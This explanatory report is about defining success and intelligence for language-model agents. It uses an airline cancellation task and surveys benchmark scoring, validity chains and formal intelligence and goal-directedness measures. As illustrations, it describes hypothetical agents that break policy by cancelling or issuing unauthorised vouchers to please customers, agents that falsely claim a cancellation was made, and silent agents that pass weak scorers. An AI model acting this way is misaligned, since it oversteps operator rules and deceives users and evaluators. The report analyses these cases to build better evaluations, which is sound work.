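# Defining intelligence and success for goal-directed language-model agents, and why it is hard to do in advance

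## What an operational definition of success has to do

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it receives an observation, takes an action (often a call to a tool, a piece of software such as a booking system), sees the result and continues towards a goal. Companies use such agents to fix bugs, search the web and answer customers. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and report a score such as the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded. Before the agent runs, someone has to decide what will count as success on each task. This is quick for a spelling test, but it can be much of the work for an agent that can send messages, alter records and take a hundred steps in an order it chooses.

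### The basic terms

An agent's environment is whatever it acts on, such as a website, a code repository, a database, a game, or a person at the other end of a chat. The trajectory is the complete record of one run. If an agent looks up a booking and then writes two messages to a customer, the trajectory holds the look-up, its result and both messages, in order. The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The same model could do well with a harness that shows it the whole conversation and badly with one that shows it only the last twenty messages. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers from January 2026, treats any evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the model and the harness together. The guide also separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final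 state of the environment. An agent may tell a customer "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation.

A second group of terms comes from measurement. A construct is the property one wants to measure, such as fever. An operational definition specifies which procedure and result count as the property being present, such as a reading above 38 °C on a thermometer under the tongue. Such a definition usually relies on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. The proxy and the construct don't always match. Hot tea, for example, raises the reading under the tongue without causing a fever. For agents, the operational definition includes a success metric, the rule that turns one or more runs into a score. The fraction of tasks solved is a success metric, though it doesn't define "solved".

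It helps to define success in writing before running the agent. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how an agent should handle an edge case. They have to settle that disagreement to write a test. An evaluator who waits until the runs are finished can also unintentionally pick the definition that suits the results.

### One request, four verdicts

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a case that illustrates most of the difficulty. A customer asks an airline's service agent to cancel a reservation. Company policy does not allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse, but it has a tool that can cancel reservations whether or not the policy permits it. Suppose that the customer bought a basic-economy ticket three days ago and that the airline allows cancellation of such tickets only within 24 hours of booking.

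An evaluator could plausibly define success in four ways: the agent completes the request, satisfies the customer, leaves the database correct, or follows policy. Here is how each definition applies to five things the agent might do.

| What the agent does | Completes the request | Satisfies the customer | Leaves the database correct | Follows policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks up the booking, explains the 24-hour rule and refuses | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
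| Cancels the reservation, politely | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Makes no tool call and sends no reply | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless the policy requires a reply |
| Tells the customer that the reservation is cancelled, but leaves it in place | No | Yes, until the customer finds out | Yes | Only if the policy has no rule against false statements |
| Refuses correctly, but reads out the booking before checking who is writing | No | Probably not | Yes | No, if the policy requires an identity check |

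The airline wants the run in the first row, but two of the four definitions count it as a failure and pass the agent that breaks the rule. The database test catches the forbidden cancellation, but it gives a proper refusal the same result as silence, a lie or a breach of privacy. Adding the policy test rules out the privacy breach, and the lie if the policy covers lying, but an agent that says nothing still passes. The definition therefore also has to require the agent to tell the customer that it will not cancel, and why.

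Existing benchmarks draw on several of these tests. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, built a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer, with 50 tasks set at an airline. They list five kinds of check from which each task can take a subset:

- a comparison of the final database with the correct one;
- assertions about the final state of the world, for instance that a phone has service;
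- assertions in ordinary language about the conversation, for instance that the agent diagnosed the cause of a fault;
- a check that the agent passed on certain information;
- a check that certain actions occurred.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the airline tasks, spells out the airline scoring rule as a product:

score = D × C

D is 1 if the database ends in exactly the state produced by replaying the task's gold actions (the actions the task's author recorded as correct) on a fresh copy, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 if the agent communicated every fact the task requires, and 0 otherwise. A language model also judges policy compliance, but its verdict does not affect the score.

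For the forbidden cancellation, the gold actions include no change to the database, so D equals 1 whenever the agent changes nothing. If the task's author lists no required facts, C equals 1 for every run. The score then depends only on whether the database is unchanged, and four of the five rows in the table earn full marks. This rule is reasonable because a database comparison gives the same answer every time, needs no judgement, and catches the violation that costs the airline money. But the score does not fully measure how well the agent follows policy, because it checks only the database.

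Im instead asks human annotators three separate questions: whether the agent correctly handled a legitimate request or properly refused an illegitimate one, whether it avoided violating the policy, and whether it made the right decision about changing the data or leaving them alone. The first question covers refusals, so an agent that explains the rule and declines an illegitimate request counts as having done the task. An agent that rightly leaves the data alone but says nothing to the user passes the third question and fails the first. This method produces three verdicts where the database comparison produces one, so someone has to decide how to combine them.

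### From ability to score

Suppose the airline cares about a particular ability: reading a booking, applying the fare rules to it and acting accordingly. The evaluator cannot observe that ability directly. What the evaluator has is a task and a score, and two inferences connect them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set this out as a chain of equivalences:

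ability ⇔ task success ⇔ positive score

They call the first link task validity, which means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the test targets. The second link, outcome validity, means that the scorer reports success if and only if the agent did the task. When both hold, the score shows whether the agent has the ability. Each "if and only if" can fail in either direction, so the chain can fail in four ways, all of which can occur in the cancellation task.

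Success does not always reflect ability. An agent that cannot read a fare rule may still succeed when the right response is to refuse, because it refuses every request. An agent that understands fare rules very well may have no chance of succeeding, because the look-up tool returns an error and the agent never gets the booking date. The score can also be wrong about whether the agent succeeded. If the agent falsely tells the customer that a booking has been cancelled, a scorer that reads only the database will still record a success. If the agent refuses and explains that the customer had "one day" to cancel, a scorer that searches the text for "24 hours" will mark the explanation as missing.

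Evaluators need a written definition of success before they can tell whether a flaw lies in the task or in the scorer. Zhu and colleagues found that, on a predecessor of the airline test, the silent agent passes impossible requests without any knowledge of ticketing rules, and they treat this as a failure of task validity. They are right if the task is to leave the database correct, since the silent agent does that, and the evaluator then needs a harder task. If the task is to refuse and explain, the silent agent never did it, so the fault lies with the scorer, and the evaluator needs one that reads the messages.

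The chain is also idealized because a single failure does not prove that an ability is missing, even on a well-built task. An agent that can apply fare rules will sometimes make mistakes, and it may also choose not to apply them, for example because it gives more weight to pleasing the customer than to the policy.

### What open-ended action adds

A multiple-choice test makes the second link almost trivial. Each question has one correct label, and the scorer compares it with the label the model chose. The answer key may contain errors, and a model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, but nobody has to assess the model's effects on the world, because all it did was choose a label.

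Barres and colleagues' formal description of their tasks shows how much more an evaluator has to specify for an agent than for a multiple-choice question. The state S has two parts, the world (the databases) and the history (every message, action and observation so far). At each turn either the agent or the customer acts, with a tool call or a message. A transition function maps the current state and the action to a new state and a new observation. A reward function R: S → [0, 1] assigns a score to the state. A multiple-choice question is a special case with a single action, no change in the world, and a reward of 1 if the label matches. For an agent, R may depend on the world, the history, or both, and the evaluator has to choose. The database comparison checks only the world, so it cannot detect a lie in the messages.

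An agent can reach an acceptable result in many ways. It can read the booking and refuse at once, or first ask why the customer wants to cancel, in case the airline makes an exception for illness. A scorer that requires one sequence of actions will fail good runs. The end state may vary too. If policy permits the agent to log the complaint or pass the customer to a human colleague, a correct refusal can leave the database in several different states, and a scorer that compares the result with one recorded state will accept only one of them. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy in a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench. The run failed the test as written, although in Anthropic's view the model had found a better solution for the customer. An airline might disagree, and checking the database more carefully would not settle whose interests define success.

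Actions also have side effects. An agent could refuse the cancellation and then, to placate the customer, issue a travel voucher that the policy does not provide for. A scorer will miss the voucher if it checks only the reservation instead of comparing the whole database. Multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, because a model that picks the right letter can't also do damage elsewhere by answering.

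The customer's replies depend on what the agent writes, so two runs of the same task can go very differently. One customer may accept the refusal, while another argues for ten turns and mentions a death in the family. In the telephone-support tasks of Barres and colleagues, the customer also has tools. Only the customer can switch off airplane mode on the phone, for example, so the agent has to get the customer to do it. A run may therefore fail partly because of the customer, and when the customer is itself a language model, it makes mistakes of its own.

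### Disagreement over the word "agent"

So far, this report has used "agent" for any language model in a loop of observation and action. Other definitions require more. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the literature and finds no standard definition; computer scientists have used the word in different ways since the 1970s. One textbook from 2026 requires that agents perceive their environment and decide autonomously, and includes network optimisation among their capabilities. A research article from the same year describes them as completing specific tasks and communicating with other agents.

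The companies that build these systems also define them differently. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. OpenAI's definition is about delegation and results, while Anthropic's is about who decides the steps. An airline system might use a language model only to recognise that a message is a cancellation request, then use ordinary code to check the booking date and send a refusal. This system plausibly meets OpenAI's definition because it handles the request without human help, but it does not meet Anthropic's because a programmer fixed the steps in advance. It might score higher on the cancellation task than every agent that chooses its own steps, but the comparison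 would provide little evidence about the ability to choose steps.

Lassiter and Bent use "agenticness" for the degree to which a system shows the characteristics that people associate with agents. They sort these characteristics into five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means consistency of memory, context and intent over time. This has a clear advantage for evaluators over a yes-or-no definition, since a system can score high on one dimension and low on another. But each dimension is itself a construct that needs its own operational definition before anyone can measure it.

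### The order of the decisions

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with which the US standards institute opened draft guidance for public comment in January 2026, divides an evaluation into three stages: define the objectives and select benchmarks, implement and run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. The order matters because each choice limits the ones after it. An evaluator who begins with the scorer, perhaps because a database comparison is cheap, has already settled what the test can measure. For an agent, the three stages break down into a longer series of decisions:

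1. What "intelligence" or competence is to mean here: knowledge of fare rules, for example, or the capacity to apply a policy that the agent has never seen.
2. How to check that the agent is pursuing the goal on which the evaluator will score it, and not some other goal such as the customer's approval.
3. Which end states, messages and actions will count as success, and which will rule it out.
4. Whether the claim extends to planning and adaptability, and if so what evidence beyond the final result will support it.
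5. What the agent gets to work with: the tools, the harness, the information and the time.
6. Who or what judges each run, and how many runs become one number.
7. How to find out whether the score still means the same thing once someone has begun to optimise it.

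## Choosing what "intelligence" is to mean

Suppose a vendor offers the airline two service agents and claims that one is more intelligent. The vendor could mean that it does well in more kinds of situations, picks up new rules faster, has more of the mental abilities of an educated adult, or only has a higher average score on some set of tasks. Researchers have defended each of these as the thing to measure, and each would require a different test.

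Two questions help in choosing between them. The first is whether the definition ranks agents before anyone has picked the tasks. If it does, the evaluator would not have to argue about which tasks count. The second is whether a high score gives the airline any reason to expect that the agent will refuse a forbidden cancellation.

### Achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed a large collection of expert definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their mathematical version, the agent sends an action to the environment at each step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. They used rewards to define the goal so that the measure would also cover machines that can't be told a goal in language. For the airline, the environment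 might give a reward for a correct refusal and none for a forbidden cancellation.

The intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
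- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference machine. The reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to rely on some such principle, and they want the measure to reward agents, on average, for applying Occam's razor well.

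It is easy to accept that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which can only play chess, scores below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations. Other consequences are more contentious. A gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers would get full marks, because only behaviour counts. Computing resources don't count either, and Legg and Hutter defend this by pointing out that nobody would rate a rat with human-level problem-solving above a human just because its brain is smaller.

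They also distinguish intelligence from success in any one case. In their example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player answers "Yes", but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Similarly, an airline agent could apply the fare rules correctly and still fail because its booking tool gave it the wrong date. Such bad luck tends to average out over many environments, but it can decide the result of a single task.

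The most obvious practical problem is that nobody can compute Υ, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest sampling environments at random and replacing K with a computable substitute that also takes running time into account. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

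The weights cause a deeper problem, which would remain even if K were computable. Take three environments whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. (Real ones would be far longer.)

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575, and agent B scores 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5375, so A is more intelligent. If the weights are reversed, so that the first environment gets 1/8 and the last gets 1/2, B leads by 0.725 to 0.275, although neither agent has changed. A much smaller shift in the weights would also put B ahead. The first environment starts with 57% of the total weight, and B overtakes A once that share drops below 54%.

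More runs would give better estimates of the rewards in the table, but no test can determine the right weights, because deciding how much each environment matters is a value judgement.

Legg and Hutter set the weights by simplicity so that they don't depend on taste or culture. But simplicity here is measured by program length, which depends on the machine that runs the program. Switching reference machines changes K by at most a constant, which is often good enough in the theory of data compression but not for ranking agents. In the table, a change of just two bits in the program lengths reverses the weights. Legg and Hutter concede that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple.

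Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Their example uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under the simplicity weights and therefore gets the highest possible Υ. They built an environment in which AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and every other first move leads to full reward forever. If a reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that opens differently scores at least 0.999. They also proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective.

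Nobody has found a satisfactory criterion for a natural machine, although Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and a defender of the measure can fairly say that nobody would choose them. A criterion could require that the machine need only a short program to imitate some standard machine, but someone would then have to choose the standard machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the simplicity weights but keeps the rest. It supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as the justification for the formula.

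So the measure can rank agents without anyone picking tasks, but only after someone picks a reference machine, and even then nobody can compute the ranking. For the airline it is close to useless. Suppose the shortest program for the airline's environment, including its bookings, fare rules and customers, were only 1,000 bits long, about the length of one sentence of plain text. The environment's weight would be about 10⁻³⁰¹, so handling every cancellation correctly rather than none would have a negligible effect on an agent's score.

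### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) criticizes how AI researchers measure progress. They pick a task that seems to require intelligence, such as chess, and build a system that does it well but turns out to be useless for anything else. Chollet argues that skill at a task is a misleading measure because developers can raise the score by writing knowledge of the task into the system or giving it unlimited practice, without improving its ability to cope with something new.

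In people, we can infer intelligence from skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and the ability that let them learn it will be useful for other things too. A machine may have reached the same level in a way that gives it no such ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise.

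The formal version measures all three as shares of a solution. Let S be the shortest program that handles the task at the required skill level, and let H(S) be its length. H(S | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given x.

- **Priors:** P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- **Experience:** E is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, added up over all steps and divided by H(S). At step t that information is H(S | system) − H(S | system, data), where "system" means the system at that step and "data" what it receives then. A slow learner that needs to see the same lesson several times accumulates more E.
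- **Generalisation difficulty:** G = H(S | T, initial system) / H(S), where T is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. G is high when that program needs a lot of rewriting before it can cope with the test.

As an example of G, suppose that every customer in the agent's practice conversations had booked more than 24 hours earlier. The shortest program that handles all of those conversations correctly is "refuse every cancellation". This program fails if the test includes a customer who booked an hour ago. An agent that handles this customer correctly has done more than compress its training conversations.

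Each task contributes, roughly,

value × skill × G / (P + E)

averaged over the courses of training the system might go through. Chollet then averages over the tasks. The invented figures below are for three agents that end up equally skilled at applying fare rules.

| Agent | P | E | G | G / (P + E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts with most of the rules built in | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
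| Starts with little and learns fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Starts with little and learns slowly | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

A benchmark of fare-rule questions would give all three the same score. On Chollet's measure, the fast learner is five times as intelligent as the agent with the built-in rules.

Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter mainly about prior knowledge, a narrower disagreement than the word "efficiency" suggests. Legg and Hutter leave out computing resources, but their measure, like Chollet's, gives slow learners lower scores, because agents lose reward while they are still learning. Legg and Hutter give the giant look-up table full marks because they care only that it works. Chollet's formula gives it almost nothing, because the table contains the whole solution from the start and never has to generalise. Which of them is right depends on what the evaluator wants to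 predict. The table will work well if the future resembles its contents.

Efficiency may not cover everything people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to skill acquisition, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Chollet would probably not object, since he says that many definitions may be valid and offers his only as a useful one.

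The greater difficulty is applying it to language models. H is Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, so nobody can compute P, E or G exactly. Even a rough estimate of P would require knowing how much of the solution was in the model's training data, and an outside evaluator rarely knows what a commercial model was trained on. Chollet proposes testing only with material that assumes no knowledge beyond what all humans are thought to be born with: objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He excludes language, which makes sense for a fair comparison between people and machines, but an evaluator can't show an agent a fare policy without using language. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series that Chollet's paper began, has an efficiency score that evaluators can compute.

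Chollet's measure can rank agents only after an evaluator has chosen the range of tasks, the value of each task, and the level of skill that counts as solving it. Chollet calls the values and skill thresholds subjective.

Chollet's definition is more helpful for the airline agent than Legg and Hutter's, largely because he says when not to use it. In his view, skill at a task is the right measure if and only if all anyone wants from the system is to handle the task as specified. If an airline's fare rules never change, it should count the agent's correct decisions, whether the agent learned the rules or came with them. If the airline rewrites its rules every few months, it needs to know how the agent handles unfamiliar rules, and the agent's record on the current ones could be misleading.

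### A profile of human abilities

Psychologists have spent more than a century working out which mental abilities people have, and an evaluator could borrow their list. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) does this. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which it calls the most empirically validated model of human intelligence.

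The theory rests on factor analysis. Psychologists give many tests to many people and look at which scores rise and fall together. If people who are good at repeating digits backwards also tend to be good at updating a list in their heads, a common factor such as working memory may explain both. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and weighted them equally in a total score. Their results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), are dated, but they show the kind of result the method produces.

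| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

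The rows are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in storing new long-term memories, and its total of 57% doesn't show either score. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the rows equally to reward breadth, and the total depends on that choice. An evaluator of text-only agents might drop vision, hearing and speed, which would raise GPT-5's total to 63% and GPT-4's to 34%.

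The order of the two models does not depend on the weights, though, because GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every row. The ranking of agents A and B could reverse only because each was better than the other at something. An advantage of publishing a profile is that readers can see whether a ranking depends on a value judgement.

The main objection is that the factor structure of human abilities need not hold for models. Factor analysis shows which abilities go together in people. It justifies using a few digit-span tests to measure working memory in general, because people who do well on those tests tend to do well on related ones. In a model, the same scores might be only weakly correlated. The table gives some reason to suspect this. A person who could not store new long-term memories would never have learned calculus, whereas GPT-5 learned its mathematics in training and could not add to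 it afterwards as a student does. Legg and Hutter raised a related worry that human test batteries rely on assumptions about the test-taker, so a machine might earn a respectable IQ while being nearly useless at anything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues test many narrow abilities directly, such as deduction, reading comprehension and recall of stories, so their list can serve as a checklist even if the broad factors don't exist in models. A list of human abilities also fits their definition of AGI, which compares a model with a human adult. These points justify using the list to show that a model lacks a particular ability. They give less support to the inference that a model with a high total will handle tasks outside the list, because that assumes the abilities are correlated in models as they are in people.

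Hendrycks and colleagues fixed the list of abilities in advance, so an evaluator can rank models without choosing which abilities matter. But they specify tasks without providing a fixed dataset. Anyone may assess a model by hand with whatever tests seem best at the time, so two careful evaluators could arrive at different scores.

The airline learns a little from such a profile. An agent with poor reading comprehension, for example, will probably misread the fare rules. Planning and adaptation, which matter for longer tasks, are only two of the five narrow abilities that share the 10% of the score given to reasoning. The test of adaptation is also quite specific, since the model has to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its answers. The profile doesn't show whether an agent that understands the 24-hour rule will keep to it when a customer pleads. Hendrycks and colleagues say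 that their score measures cognitive abilities and does not directly predict automation. The profile may be most useful after a failure, as a list of possible causes. An agent that reads the booking date correctly and gets it wrong ten messages later may have a problem with working memory.

### Giving up the word

Some researchers would rather stop asking about intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that the concept has no stable definition in any of the disciplines that use it, and that tests of it fail to predict what users care about. They compared models' scores on two versions of ARC, the reasoning test that grew out of Chollet's paper, with the same models' standing on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences. A model that did better on ARC did not necessarily do better on LMArena, and the ARC results also did not match the pattern of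 results on practical tasks such as extracting names from text.

Dhar and colleagues find three assumptions behind intelligence tests. Generality means that a system should do well across many tasks, stability that some fixed set of tasks will go on representing what matters, and realism that a single underlying property, intelligence, explains the scores. They keep generality and drop the other two. They illustrate the assumptions with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and gets a robot that fails at polo. The third searches for a general "athletic intelligence", which can't reconcile the sports' conflicting demands.

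They define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

E(M) = the average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is model M's performance on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. This is very nearly Legg and Hutter's measure, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates as the value an agent achieves across a class of environments, weighted by a prior that one can vary. The formula here has the same form, with tasks in place of environments and Q in place of the prior. Agents A and B could therefore swap ranks here too, depending on Q. Dhar and colleagues require a "diverse and representative" sample of tasks, but someone still has to decide what the sample should represent.

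They recognise that an average can mislead, since one of two models with the same mean may fail on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. So they also plot success against difficulty and treat a model as more general when its successes cluster in a narrow band. Oddly, their formula can rate a weaker model as more general than a stronger one. A model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond gets a generality of 3.46, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 4 gets 0.43. The score describes how a model's successes are spread across difficulty levels, and is safe to use only alongside a measure of how much the model can do.

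The best reply to Dhar and colleagues is that their guarantee assumes future tasks will come from the same distribution as the tasks sampled. An average over tasks drawn from Q is good evidence about other tasks from Q, and by their theorem, testing on several tasks tightens the guarantee. But Q changes when the airline rewrites its fare policy. Anyone who expects the agent to cope is assuming that it has some ability to apply written rules that will carry over to the new policy. That is a modest form of the realism Dhar and colleagues want to discard. One can believe in such an ability without believing in a single general intelligence, but it's hard to see how an evaluator could make predictions about new conditions without assuming one or the other.

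Their evidence from LMArena is also weaker than it looks, because a measure of ability need not agree with a measure of what people like. A test of rule-following should disagree with customer ratings whenever customers want the rule broken, as in the cancellation task. The mismatch with practical tasks is more of a problem for anyone who treats ARC as a measure of general competence.

Generality cannot rank agents until someone picks the tasks, because Q is the choice of tasks. This makes it the most useful of the definitions for the airline, which can set Q to match its own customers. The airline still has to choose whether to weight requests by how often they occur or by how serious a mistake would be. Suppose that 95 of every 100 cancellation requests are permitted and 5 are forbidden. One agent cancels everything and gets 95 right. Another mishandles five of the permitted requests but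 refuses all the forbidden ones, so it also gets 95 right. Only the airline can judge how much more heavily to count the forbidden requests. If it counts each one as heavily as ten permitted requests, the first agent scores 66% and the second 97%.

### What the airline should measure

The airline needs to know whether the agent can apply a written policy to a booking, including a policy it has not seen before, since policies change. It does not need to settle what intelligence is to find this out. This approach uses the weighted average from Dhar and colleagues and Chollet's concern with novelty, but not his formula. A good result would show only that the agent is competent at cancellations under written rules, and the vendor would need other evidence to call it intelligent.

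The written definition of success for the airline agent therefore begins with this clause:

> *Competence means deciding correctly, from the customer's booking and the written fare policy supplied for the test, whether the airline permits the cancellation, and acting on that decision. Some tests use a policy that is new to the agent. Before the first run, the airline states the mix of requests and how heavily each kind counts.*

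## Checking whether the agent pursues the goal it is scored on

Suppose the airline's agent cancels the basic-economy ticket that the customer bought three days ago. It has failed the test, for at least three possible reasons. It may be unable to work out that three days is longer than 24 hours. It may be able to do the task but not try, for instance by skipping the look-up and taking the customer's word for the booking date. Or it may recognize that the rule forbids the cancellation and cancel anyway to please the customer.

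The explanations call for different fixes, since practice with dates won't help an agent that never checks the date. They also predict different behaviour on other requests. An agent that can't compare dates will fail as often with calm customers as with angry ones, while an agent that seeks approval will fail mostly with angry ones. To tell these agents apart, the evaluator needs a way to decide when software is pursuing a goal.

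### When it makes sense to attribute a goal

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) proposed a test that does not require finding the goal inside the system. An observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. In his view, if it reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, the system has those beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them.

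The intentional stance has to provide predictions that we could not easily get in another way. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but if we assume that the player wants to win, perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Dennett contrasts this with a lectern. If we say that the lectern wants to remain at the centre of the civilised world, we correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that it would.

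The airline agent that never replies is a lot like the lectern. The description "it wants to uphold the fare policy" correctly predicts that the agent will leave a forbidden booking alone, but so does "it does nothing". The evaluator needs cases where the two descriptions predict different behavior, such as a customer who booked an hour ago and is entitled to cancel.

Rich Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward), applied Dennett's idea to intelligence. In an interview published by AIhub, he called intelligence "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", which leaves open what it takes to have a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises the answer Sutton gave in a 2016 essay, that a goal-seeking system is one we understand better in terms of its outcomes than its mechanisms. For example, a resident should think of a thermostat as trying to keep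 the house at a certain temperature, but a technician repairing it should think about the mechanism.

On this account, whether the thermostat has a goal depends on the observer. Dennett agrees that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but he says that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". Two evaluators may describe the airline agent differently, but the agent's behavior determines whose predictions are correct.

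### Predicting behaviour from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Their main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The calculation has four steps:

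1. Draw a causal model. The position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Write the goal as a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Construct a range of hypothetical mice. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, take the behaviour that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. The range includes imperfect mice because a mouse can want cheese without always finding it.
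4. Find the hypothetical mouse that best predicts the real one, and compare its predictions with those of a coin flip.

With a single decision, each hypothetical mouse chooses a move with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the move). A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and one with a very high β almost always makes the best move. The score is then

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(move) − ln(1 / number of moves)]

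where P is the probability that the hypothetical mouse gives to the move the real mouse made.

Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The hypothetical mouse that best predicts it also does so 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting with a coin flip gives an average of ln 0.5 = −0.69. The real mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

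A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and they note that one could add a minus sign to results worse than chance. An airline should add the minus sign, because otherwise an agent that makes every cancellation the policy forbids and refuses every one it permits would score the same as an agent that follows the policy perfectly.

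MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a small grid where wind could blow the agent towards a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then kept the agent's behaviour optimal but enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, and the score for reaching the target fell again. When many behaviours would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The airline's database comparison has this problem when a request is forbidden, because even an agent that says nothing passes.

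MEG is hard to use on a language-model agent. The evaluator must be able to run other behaviours in the same environment, and the calculation may be intractable for large problems. The score also depends heavily on which variables the evaluator includes. Any system that behaves deterministically is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model against the text it writes. If the evaluator leaves out what the agent is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

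Even a perfect calculation would not answer the airline's question. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 whether it is very hungry but has a poor sense of smell, or smells the cheese perfectly well but doesn't much want it.

### Separating ability from effort

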